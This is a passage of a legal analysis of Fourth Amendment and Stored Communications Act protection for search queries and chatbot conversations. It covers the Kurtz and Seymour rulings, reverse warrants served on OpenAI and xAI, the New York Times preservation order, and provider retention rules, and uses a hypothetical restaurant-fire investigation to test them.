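Okello Chatrie's phone logged his movements automatically, so a court could treat his case differently from one about chatbot prompts. Google searches are more like prompts because people type them deliberately, and the company answers them and keeps a copy. Colorado's supreme court considered such searches in 2023, and Pennsylvania's in 2025. Both ruled before *Chatrie*, and judges in the two states drew opposite conclusions from Google's terms.

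Police in both cases used a reverse keyword warrant to learn who had searched for certain words. The detective in the restaurant fire already has a suspect and wants records from only one account, but the cases still matter because the judges discussed whether people keep any constitutional rights in what they type into a search box.

### Searches for a victim's address

In July 2016 a man abducted a woman from her secluded home in Northumberland County, Pennsylvania, while her husband worked an overnight shift. He drove her to another place, raped her and left her 0.7 miles from her house. The state police had no suspect, but a trooper thought the attacker had probably looked her up. He got a warrant for records of anyone who had searched Google for her name or address in the week before the attack.

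According to Justice Donohue's dissent in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025), Google found fourteen matching IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection). Someone using one of them had searched for the woman's address twice, a few hours before the attack. The police traced that connection to the home of John Kurtz, whom they had not suspected. They watched him, obtained his DNA and matched it to the crime. A jury convicted him of attacks on several victims, and the trial court sentenced him to 59 to 280 years.

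In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction, but the justices did not agree on why. Justice David Wecht, writing for three of the seven justices, concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches under the federal or the state constitution. Chief Justice Todd, concurring in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), and two colleagues saw no need to decide that question, because the police had a warrant and she thought they had shown probable cause for it. One of the two, Justice Sallie Mundy, added that she would agree with Wecht if she had to decide. Orin Kerr, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), calls it unusual "to state a position but not take the position."

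Patel, in *Can Law Enforcement Access Google Search Data Without a Warrant?*, reports that the court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in general search records. That overstates the decision, since only three justices joined that view. Todd observed that a Pennsylvania statute appears to require a warrant for such records anyway. Donohue pointed out that legislators had copied the statute almost word for word from the Stored Communications Act, and she read it as covering searches. Her reading supports Pfefferkorn's argument that words typed to a machine are the contents of a communication, but she dissented alone.

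### What Wecht and Donohue made of Google's warnings

Wecht read *Carpenter* as a case about people who cannot avoid leaving a trail, and he thought internet users can avoid leaving one. They can telephone a restaurant to book a table or go to the library to read about dinosaurs. In his view, a person who types a query and presses Enter has chosen to give the words to a third party.

Wecht also relied on Google's privacy policy, which users could reach from its home page. In it, Google disclosed that it collected their data and would give it to the police in response to an enforceable warrant. Wecht treated users as knowing this whether or not they had read the policy. He considered Google's own standards for handing over data irrelevant.

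Donohue read the same policy as a promise. Google had said it would share personal information outside the company only with the user's consent or for legal reasons, such as an enforceable government request. She asked why Google would insist on such a request if people had no privacy in their searches. Her reading fits the words better, because a company that lists when it will give data to the police is also telling users that it will otherwise refuse. Kerr thinks neither justice should have relied on the policy, because terms of service do not change Fourth Amendment rights "up or down."

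### The argument that users had a more private option

Wecht limited his conclusion to "general, unprotected internet use." He suggested that the result might differ for someone who had taken steps to search more privately, such as using a browser's private mode, regularly deleting their history, or using a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address.

A prosecutor could say much the same about chatbots. The restaurant owner could have used a temporary chat that the provider soon erases, or run a freely available model on the office computer. The second option is the prosecutor's better example because it does much the same job without a third party, whereas a cell phone call requires a carrier.

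Donohue accused Wecht of offering a "subscription model of constitutional rights" and answered that most of these precautions do not affect what he cared about. Private browsing and deletion clear the record on the user's device, but the search company can keep its own copy. A VPN hides who is searching, but Google still receives the query. If giving words to a third party ends their privacy, careful users lose it too. She also noted that the police cannot know who took precautions when they first ask Google for the records, so the need for a warrant can't depend on that.

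Her first answer does not work against a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer, because that user does keep the words from everyone else. But the argument that a safer option existed would also have defeated people whom courts have protected. Katz could have met his bookmaker in person, and Warshak could have mailed sealed letters. Taking a precaution helps to prove that someone expected privacy, but a person who skipped the safest option may still have expected it.

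Wecht's list also fits badly with the comparison between deleted chats and trash. He counted deletion as a way to protect one's searches, whereas a prosecutor arguing abandonment would call it throwing them away. On Wecht's approach, a user who regularly deletes chats might have a stronger privacy claim than one who keeps them all. This would help the restaurant owner less, because the owner deleted only one chat, the morning after a fire.

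### Searches for a house that burned

On August 5, 2020, a fire killed five people in a Denver house. A neighbor's camera had recorded three masked people there with what looked like a gas canister. Detectives still had no suspect after more than two months and at least 23 warrants. They reasoned that the arsonists would have looked up the address beforehand.

Google refused the first two keyword warrants from the police, which asked for users' names and then for their location data. It complied with a third, which asked only for device identifiers and IP addresses, and returned 61 searches by eight accounts in the fifteen days before the fire. The police used another warrant to get the names behind the five accounts in Colorado. They ruled out two people and identified three suspects, including Gavin Seymour, whom prosecutors charged with murder.

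In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023), Justice Hood wrote for four of the seven justices that Seymour had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his search history. He based this only on the Colorado Constitution. The Colorado court had rejected the third-party doctrine decades earlier, protecting bank records and dialed telephone numbers. Hood noted that most federal courts still apply the doctrine to information people share with online companies.

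Justice Monica Márquez replied in dissent that the federal cases he cited were about IP addresses, which computers use to route traffic, while the Denver police had asked about words people typed. She, the colleague who joined her and a third justice thought the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment as well. Her distinction is sound, and the Supreme Court had already relied on it in *Smith*.

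Hood based the Fourth Amendment ruling on seizure instead. Google's agreement says that users own their content, and a Google specialist testified that this includes search histories. Owners have a right to exclude others and control who gets copies. Hood therefore held that copying the history for the police meaningfully interfered with Seymour's possession of it, even though Seymour could still open it. The seizure holding rests on both the U.S. and Colorado constitutions, but Hood limited it to Google because other companies' terms may differ.

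The seizure theory could help a chatbot user who loses the privacy argument, because a person can share something and still own it. But the user would have to show ownership of the log, which Miller could not do with his bank records. Hood cited an article by Kerr to support the idea that copying data is a seizure, but Kerr found the *Seymour* ruling unpersuasive on that point.

Seymour still could not keep the evidence out of his trial. Hood assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because the police had no grounds to suspect any particular Google user. But he concluded that the officers had acted in good faith, because no court had yet recognized a constitutional right in Google search histories, the detective had written a detailed eight-page affidavit, and two judges had approved versions of the warrant. Justice Maria Berkenkotter agreed that the evidence was admissible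 but warned that officers could not reasonably rely on such a warrant in the future.

### What Chatrie leaves of Kurtz

Six months before *Chatrie*, Kerr wrote that *Kurtz* raised a hard question that could go either way under *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* has since removed most of the support for Wecht's answer. Wecht adopted a test under which people have no expectation of privacy in records whose creation they can limit. Chatrie could have prevented Google's records of his movements by leaving Location History off, and the Supreme Court still found a search. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Justice Alito made a point similar to Wecht's about Google's warnings, but it did not persuade the majority.

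A court could still reach Wecht's result for a different reason, by following Alito, who thought the third-party doctrine still covers Google searches, and saying that someone who types a query wants Google to have it. But a search for an abortion clinic would then have less protection than the phone's record of the trip there, which is hard to justify. Wecht's reading of the Pennsylvania Constitution would not help the police either, because a state constitution cannot reduce federal protection.

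Las Vegas police investigating a homicide obtained a warrant for data on people who had searched for particular keywords. Google is contesting it, as Aldrete reported in *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (2026). In Denver, the company objected to two warrants and then complied with a narrower one. A general-warrant objection makes sense only if the Constitution protects the records, so the Nevada court may have to decide whether it protects searches.

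### From a query to a conversation

Search queries are usually short and often ambiguous. Hood admitted that people look up addresses for innocent reasons all the time. Someone who searches for "kitchen fire investigation" could be an insurance adjuster or a novelist. In a chat, the restaurant owner might also mention a failing business, the insurance policy and the old fryer, which would leave the detective much less to guess.

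What the extra words in a prompt reveal should matter more than length in deciding whether the police need a warrant, since Kagan rejected a test based on length alone in *Chatrie*. Donohue imagined an eighteen-year-old who lives with her parents and types "teen pregnancy resources" into Google before she is ready to tell them. The same person might give a chatbot the dates, the father's name and her reasons for keeping quiet. A prosecutor could answer that months of searches also reveal a great deal, and Donohue thought they amount to a biography of the user, but that is a reason to protect both searches and prompts.

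Search engines are harder to do without than chatbots, which helps police who want chatbot prompts. Donohue compared using Google to using a light switch, because nobody expects people to go back to candles. Chatbots are newer, and someone who avoids them can still search the web. A judge who followed Wecht would therefore find it easier to call a prompt voluntary than a query. Under *Chatrie* this difference should matter little, because Kagan refused to make constitutional rights depend on how many people use a service.

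A search engine mostly directs people to pages that others have written, while a chatbot composes the answer itself. This difference could help either side. It strengthens the prosecutor's argument that the provider is the recipient of a prompt.

However, a record of the replies also shows what the user read, and courts are wary of letting the police see that. Hood held that a Google search can be expressive activity, so judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" and leave officers as little discretion as possible. He doubted that a search term alone was expressive enough for this protection, but he thought that opening a web page to get information was expressive enough, like buying a book. A conversation log contains both the question and the information the user received, so it fits his reasoning more easily than a list of queries. His reasoning affects how narrow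 a warrant must be, not whether the police need one.

Search engine and chatbot companies both keep what users type, but for somewhat different purposes. Donohue noted that Google keeps signed-in users' searches for eighteen months by default, though few people have much reason to reread them. Chatbot companies save chats so that users can continue them, which makes chats more like the documents and calendars that Kagan mentioned.

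Some chatbots also carry details from old conversations into new ones. A log from the week of the fire could include something the owner told the chatbot a year earlier about a divorce or an illness. So a judge who limits a warrant to a few weeks might unintentionally give the detective much older material. The judge would need to specify both the dates of the chats and whether the warrant covers details carried over from earlier ones.

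## The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts

In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a reverse warrant ordering OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, to identify a user from what he had typed. It was much narrower than the keyword warrants in *Kurtz* and *Seymour*. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. There may be earlier ones that are still sealed, as this one was until October.

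### The prompt about Sherlock Holmes and Q

Agents from Homeland Security Investigations were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet where special software hides who runs a site and who visits it. They had a username but no real name. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and passed on some of his prompts and its replies. According to the Congressional Research Service, he had asked it "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" (Q is a nearly all-powerful alien in the television series.)

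The question was unrelated to the crimes, but it was useful because hardly anyone else would have typed it. The warrant described the account by the prompt, which the government dated to about April 18, 2025, and by ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to supply identifying details for that month, such as the user's name, login information, IP addresses and session records. Brewster reported that the government also wanted payment data and details of the user's other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

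The administrator had a weak claim to privacy in the prompts he had shown the agent, because courts have long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the person is working for the police. But he had not shown the agent his other chats. Similarly, if he had read one page of a diary aloud, the police would still have needed a warrant to take the diary and read the other pages.

### A reverse warrant for one person

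The Maine warrant was a reverse warrant because agents started from a prompt and asked the company whose it was, but it was much narrower than a dragnet. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn contrasts it with a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address, which could cover an arsonist, party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The Maine agents already had evidence against the person they were looking for, and only an account with that prompt and those long replies could match. ChatGPT usually words its answers differently each time, so even another user who had asked about Holmes and Q would probably not have received the same reply.

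Although the agents were careful, OpenAI presumably had to search other people's stored conversations to find the right one. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch thought that compelling a company to go through a user's data is a search of that user's property. If he is right, even a reverse warrant that produces one name may begin with a search of many people's chats. The practical intrusion is small when a computer looks for an exact match and nobody reads the rest, but the defendant in that case made the same complaint about Google's first step, and the Supreme Court did not resolve it.

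The next warrant may also be written less carefully. Suppose the detective in the restaurant fire had no suspect and used a warrant to make a chatbot's provider name everyone in the county who had asked how investigators recognize arson. As Pfefferkorn points out, a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find a hundred. The provider might not need the exact words, since it could have its own model search for chats on the subject, however people had phrased them. That would make a reverse prompt warrant broader than a keyword warrant and much harder for a judge to limit, because somebody would have to decide which conversations were close enough to the subject.

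OpenAI has one ground for refusing such a request. Its policy requires the government to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue." The Maine warrant arguably met that requirement, but the detective's would not. A company can drop such a policy, though, and Google's experience suggests that the requests could then multiply quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn.

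She also cites Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi accepted a similar constitutional objection in 2024, when it held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on reverse warrants for chatbots.

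### Grok prompts from a known suspect

Police will usually already know whose chats they want. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an FBI affidavit about Simon Tuck, whom the government accuses of a long harassment campaign against a woman's husband. Tuck allegedly sent police to the couple's home with false reports, told the husband's employer that he was a child abuser, and threatened mass shootings in the husband's name.

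In January 2026 the FBI got a warrant for Tuck's conversations with xAI's Grok. It received prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the man's wife. According to the FBI, Tuck also used Grok to write a complaint about the man to his employer. The prompts were evidence of what Tuck was thinking, but he had also allegedly used them to carry out part of the harassment, which makes it fairly easy to show probable cause for reading them.

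The warrant itself is sealed. It is still informative that the FBI got one, because xAI's published policy does not clearly insist on it.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Investigators in both cases got warrants, but it is less clear whether a statute required them to. The Stored Communications Act regulates two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. One company can be both, and the lawyers on the panel that Perkins Coie describes thought many chatbots probably qualify as both.

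A chatbot fits the second category more easily, because a user sends words to a company's computers, which process them and return a result. Salgado and Pell argue from the Act's legislative history that AI companies are at least remote computing services, and Pfefferkorn reads them as implying that the companies are electronic communication services too. The cases she cites on website traffic support that conclusion.

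There is also a good case that the Act covers what the user and the chatbot write. It defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A question about fire investigators and the chatbot's answer both plainly meet that definition.

If a chatbot is only a remote computing service, the text of the Stored Communications Act lets the government get even recent chats with a subpoena or court order and notice to the user. Police need a warrant only if the chatbot also counts as an electronic communication service or if the constitutional ruling in *Warshak* applies. Pfefferkorn's argument for a warrant therefore depends on the website cases as well as on the definition of contents.

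She finds further support in the affidavit for the Maine warrant. The agent cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of provider, and she suggests treating this as a concession that the Act applies to AI companies and that the government must therefore get a warrant. She admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. A prosecutor could also answer that, for remote computing services, the cited provision lists a warrant as only one of several options, so citing it does not concede that a warrant is required.

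### Data that the company also uses for itself

A bigger problem for users is that the Act's rule on remote computing services covers only communications that the company keeps "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer. The rule also excludes a company that is authorized to look at the contents to provide other services. A provider that trains later models on its users' chats keeps them for more than one purpose. The prosecutor could argue that the rule therefore doesn't protect those chats, and that the detective can get them with an ordinary subpoena, without the notice the Act would otherwise require.

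A murder case in California is testing a version of this argument. Adrian Pina is charged with killing his brother, Samuel. His lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, hoping to show that Samuel had a violent character. Snap refused and Meta ignored the subpoena. When the trial judge ordered them to comply, they argued that the Act barred them from disclosing the messages. A criminal defendant cannot get a warrant, so under their reading of the Act, Pina had no way to force them to produce the contents.

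In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled against the companies, holding that they fall "outside the strictures of the Act" because they can access their customers' information and use it for their own business. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the messages were to go to the trial judge for private review, so Pina would not automatically have received all of them.

The ruling has some basis in the text, since Congress wrote "solely" and in 1986 was thinking of companies that stored a hospital's records without any interest in their contents. But the word appears in the rule for remote computing services, not in the definition of an electronic communication service, and the court put the companies outside the Act altogether. Email companies have long scanned messages for spam and, in some cases, for advertising. If any business use of stored messages put a company outside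 the Act, the Act would no longer protect much of the email it was written for.

In a brief filed with two other groups, EFF makes the related argument that people reasonably expect a provider to keep their communications from outsiders even though the provider can access them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asked the state supreme court to keep such companies within the Act (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, 2025). A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the decision sweeping and said Congress should update the statute whatever the court does.

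The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024. The parties finished their briefs in January 2025, according to *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a page kept by the California appeals firm GMSR. The case was still pending in July 2026. Federal judges don't have to follow a state court's reading of federal law, but they would probably take this one seriously because so many technology companies are in California.

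If the Court of Appeal's reading stands, chatbot companies will be more exposed to it than Snap and Meta, because training on chats uses people's words more directly than running a message through a spam filter does. The companies could reply that training improves the processing service the user asked for. That argument is reasonably strong when training fixes a model that answers badly, but weaker when it builds a new model to sell to other customers.

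The results would also be strange, because many chatbots let users turn training off. If two people asked the same question, the Act might protect only the one who had turned it off. Nothing in the Act suggests that Congress wanted protection to depend on that setting.

In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former U.S. attorney, notes that law enforcement could argue that people have no privacy in chats used to train AI models. Prosecutors could also use that argument against a Fourth Amendment claim. Diggs expects many more warrants like the one in Maine, which the firm identifies as part of *United States v. Hoehner*.

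On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California added to the uncertainty by finding that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Act, among other reasons, for keeping the killer's chat logs sealed in lawsuits against the company over a school shooting in British Columbia.

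Prosecutors will quote that finding, but it gives them limited support because the judge was deciding whether to keep court records secret, not whether police may use a subpoena to get a living user's chats. OpenAI had to give compelling reasons for secrecy and did not. Still, its failure to persuade a court that the Act covers its own product suggests that the question is not settled in users' favor.

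### What the police can get without a warrant

The Act protects records about an account much less than the account's contents. With a subpoena, the government can get a customer's name and address, the times and lengths of their sessions, how long they have had the account, the IP addresses they used, and how they paid, including a card or bank account number. The government does not have to notify the customer. For most other non-content records, it needs a court order, which requires less than probable cause.

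In the restaurant case, police could therefore lawfully use a subpoena to learn that the owner had a paid account and was logged in late at night three days before the fire, but not to obtain the question about fire investigators. Some records are harder to classify. Chatbots often give each conversation a short title, and a title such as "Signs of arson in kitchen fires" reveals the substance of the chat, so it should count as contents even if it appears in a list of sessions. A saved note about what the user has told the chatbot should also count as contents.

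Much of the identifying information in the Maine case was also the sort that a subpoena covers, but the agents didn't have an account name to put in one. OpenAI had to use the contents of a conversation to find the account, which is a good reason to require a warrant even when the police want only a name.

If a court decides that the Act does not cover a chatbot, these distinctions would no longer apply under federal statute. A prosecutor could then subpoena the titles, prompts and replies together, and only the Constitution, a state law or the company's objection could prevent it. The Act's limits on what a company may hand over voluntarily would not apply either.

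### What the companies ask for

OpenAI requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" for user content, which avoids much of this uncertainty, at least for its own users. In response to a warrant, it may produce both users' input and the model's output. A detective who sent it a subpoena for the restaurant owner's chat should get a refusal.

xAI's policy is harder to interpret. The company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant." This may mean only that it will accept a subpoena for a name and require a warrant for a chat, as the Act's structure would suggest. But it doesn't commit xAI to that, and a user could not rely on the sentence to show that the company had promised to hold out for a warrant. Google's general privacy policy, which divided the justices in *Kurtz*, has a similar gap, because an "enforceable government request" can be something less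 than a warrant.

The known number of requests is small. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. These include demands for any kind of user data, so the total doesn't measure how often the government read a conversation. By October 2025, some 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Pfefferkorn expects requests to keep rising because investigators tend to copy methods that have worked for others.

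Users also depend on the companies to object for them, because a warrant often comes with an order not to tell the user. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight such orders, and whether it would resist a warrant based on prompts about protests or abortion. OpenAI's policy on warrants answers neither question. A warrant requirement is of limited use to a user who does not know that the police have a warrant for their data and that it is far too broad.

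### Why the courts have not decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a motion to suppress chatbot logs that police obtained from a provider. In *United States v. Kim*, a Manhattan case involving a defendant's chat records, the judge left him free to claim privilege over specific items later, according to the legal publisher Best Lawyers. Privilege, which protects certain confidential communications such as those with a lawyer, is a separate issue from whether police need a warrant for other users' chats.

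The companies' policies and the government's caution help explain why courts have said so little about the constitutional question. A defendant can best raise it when the police have taken a chat without a warrant, as they took Warshak's emails. Those cases rarely arise if OpenAI refuses subpoenas and federal agents get warrants anyway. Prosecutors have little reason to create one, because they can usually meet the standard for a warrant when they have a real suspect. If they used a subpoena instead, they would risk losing the evidence and setting a precedent that helps other defendants.

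When police have a warrant, a judge has several ways to avoid deciding whether reading a chat is a search. If the warrant is valid, the defendant loses either way, which was Chief Justice Todd's approach in *Kurtz*. If the warrant is defective, the judge can still admit the chat if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. A suspect like the one in Maine has an especially weak case, because the agents had specific evidence and asked for an account that only one person was likely to match. Many defendants also plead guilty before a judge has to rule.

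This arrangement protects users reasonably well, but it is fragile. A court could narrow the Act, a company could start accepting subpoenas, or a local prosecutor could find a provider that already does. The police would then have an incentive to stop getting warrants before any court had ruled that warrants were required.

The police also had a warrant in *Chatrie*, and the Supreme Court still ruled that they had conducted a search. But the ruling came seven years after the robbery, and largely because geofence warrants were so broad that defendants kept challenging them. The first important decision on chatbots could similarly come from a warrant for everyone who typed a certain kind of prompt. It could also come from a case in which a less cautious detective sends a subpoena, the company doesn't object, and the detective has to defend the subpoena when the chat is used at trial.

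## The New York Times order and deleted chats

In May 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers wanted the chats as evidence in a copyright lawsuit, and no police officer or prosecutor had asked for them.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Chat logs could show how often that happened. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company preserve everything, but she asked whether it could segregate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI's lawyers responded by citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, but by May they still had not said whether the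 company would keep those chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 therefore directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted," even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and the deleted ones would add little. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If users did this, the deleted chats would be more likely than the others to show people getting around the paywall.

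In June, OpenAI (2025) argued to the district judge, Sidney Stein, that the order disregarded its users' privacy decisions. Stein rejected the objection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. A prosecutor could draw a similar inference about the restaurant owner, who deleted a chat the morning after a fire. But that inference would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the owner abandoned the chat, because people who delete a chat to hide it still care who reads it.

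### Which chats OpenAI had to keep

The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025). It also covered most businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts. OpenAI would therefore have had to keep the restaurant owner's deleted chat if it came from a free account, but would have erased the same question on schedule if an employee of a large company had deleted it from an Enterprise account.

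OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains the publishers had listed, many of them small news sites.

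In October 2025 Lightcap said that the remaining chats dated from April to September of that year. He said that only a small legal and security team could open them, that OpenAI could use them only to meet legal obligations, and that it would not give them to the Times or the court "at this time." A search warrant is a legal obligation, so a chat that an American user deleted in July 2025 could be available to the police long after OpenAI would normally have erased it, because of a lawsuit in which the user had no part.

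The publishers dispute that OpenAI obeyed the order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations chosen for a sample because they had disappeared. They also accuse the company of hiding its ability to search its logs. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). If these allegations are right, a detective can't assume that a deleted chat survived, even if a court order required OpenAI to keep it.

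### The order for 20 million logs

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million ordinary conversations, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected that proposal in November, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found them adequately protected because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

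That phrase should count for little in a dispute over a warrant, though prosecutors will like it because it sounds like *Miller*, the bank records case. Stein was deciding what one side in a civil lawsuit had to show the other, which requires a judge to weigh privacy against the value of the evidence. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he found users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded. He did not find that users had no privacy interests, and he relied on safeguards to protect their privacy. The detective in the restaurant case wants the chats of one known person rather than an anonymous sample. Stein also ruled six months before the Supreme Court rejected the opt-in argument in *Chatrie*.

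Removing names is an imperfect safeguard because, as Lee points out, whether it works depends on what people reveal in their chats. If the owner had described a failing restaurant on a particular street, anyone in the town could probably have worked out who was asking. OpenAI first tried to solve this problem with an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions, according to the News Plaintiffs, and Wang called the result unusable. The company produced a less heavily redacted version a week later. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs.

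### How long providers keep chats

Without a court order, each company decides how long to keep chats. ChatGPT saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late 2026. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it for the user. The company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons, and for chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Files that the user saved separately also remain. If the restaurant owner had uploaded the insurance policy, the file could still exist after the chat about it was deleted.

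Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, an undated help page, gives the same 30-day limit for deleted chats with its chatbot, Claude. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. It introduced that period in 2025 and gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose whether to allow training. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. A flag could therefore affect what police can obtain more than the user's deletions or settings do.

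As of late 2025, Google erased saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, though users could shorten or lengthen that period. If a human reviewer had looked at a chat, Google kept a copy, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. At that time, xAI's rules for Grok were closer to OpenAI's, with a 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats and exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

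Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but the provider may still have a copy. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, also current in late 2026, says the company may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes but does not train models on it. Google's limit in 2025 was 72 hours. Someone who chooses a temporary chat can answer the abandonment argument better than the restaurant owner can. That person asked for privacy before typing anything, so a prosecutor can't point to a later moment when they threw the chat away.

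### One deleted chat, day by day

Suppose the restaurant owner's provider follows OpenAI's rules. On day 0 the owner deletes the chat, on day 10 the detective demands that the provider preserve it, and on day 60 a judge issues a warrant.

The detective's demand would rely on section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act. That provision lets a government agency require a provider to preserve records and other evidence the provider already has while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The demand lasts 90 days, and the agency can renew it for another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval or have to state grounds for suspicion, but the demand does not entitle the police to read anything.

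| Day | What exists | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider's copy, now due for erasure | The provider, and police with a warrant. The owner can no longer open it. |
| 10 | The same copy, which the provider must now preserve | The provider. The detective cannot read it yet. |
| 30 | Only the preserved copy, since the normal deadline for erasure has passed | The provider, and police with a warrant |
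| 60 | The preserved copy, and soon a second copy in police hands | The provider, and the detective once it complies with the warrant |
| 100 | The police copy. The provider may erase its own unless the police have renewed the demand. | The police and prosecutors |

Without the demand on day 10, the warrant on day 60 would probably produce nothing. Even the demand might come too late, because the provider should erase the chat within 30 days and could do so sooner.

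Until then, the copy can be easy to use. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables" before it deletes or compresses them. They also quote OpenAI as telling the court in May 2026 that it holds even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back."

Other facts would change the timeline. If day 0 had fallen in July 2025, the Times order would have required OpenAI to keep the chat even if the detective did nothing. If Anthropic's systems had flagged the chat, a copy might last two years. And if a court decided that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, the detective's demand would have no force under section 2703(f), and the provider could let the chat be deleted.

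### Pressing delete as putting out the trash

A prosecutor who wanted to use the chat without a warrant could argue that the owner chose to get rid of it and kept no way to recover it. Under the provider's published rule, a copy could exist for another 30 days, just as people who put out their trash at night know it will sit there until morning. The prosecutor could add that the owner, like Alan Scott, tried to destroy evidence and did not quite succeed, and that Scott lost even though he went to more trouble by shredding his papers.

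This argument works even if the Constitution fully protects saved chats, because people can abandon things that the police would otherwise need a warrant to search. It also doesn't depend on whether the provider receives the chats or merely stores them.

The owner's lawyer could start by pointing out that deleting a chat is a request to destroy it, but would need to go further, since Scott wanted his papers destroyed too. Scott shredded the papers himself and left the strips where anyone could take them, whereas the owner relied on a company that had offered to delete the chat. A better comparison would be a business that drops its papers into a shredding contractor's locked bin.

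The lawyer could add that no stranger can reach the provider's copy. That distinguishes the chats from the trash in *Greenwood* and *Scott*, which was in bags on a public street, but not from the wastebasket in *Abel*, which no passer-by could reach and which the hotel chose to let the FBI search. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it generally bars a provider from voluntarily giving police its copy, with exceptions such as emergencies.

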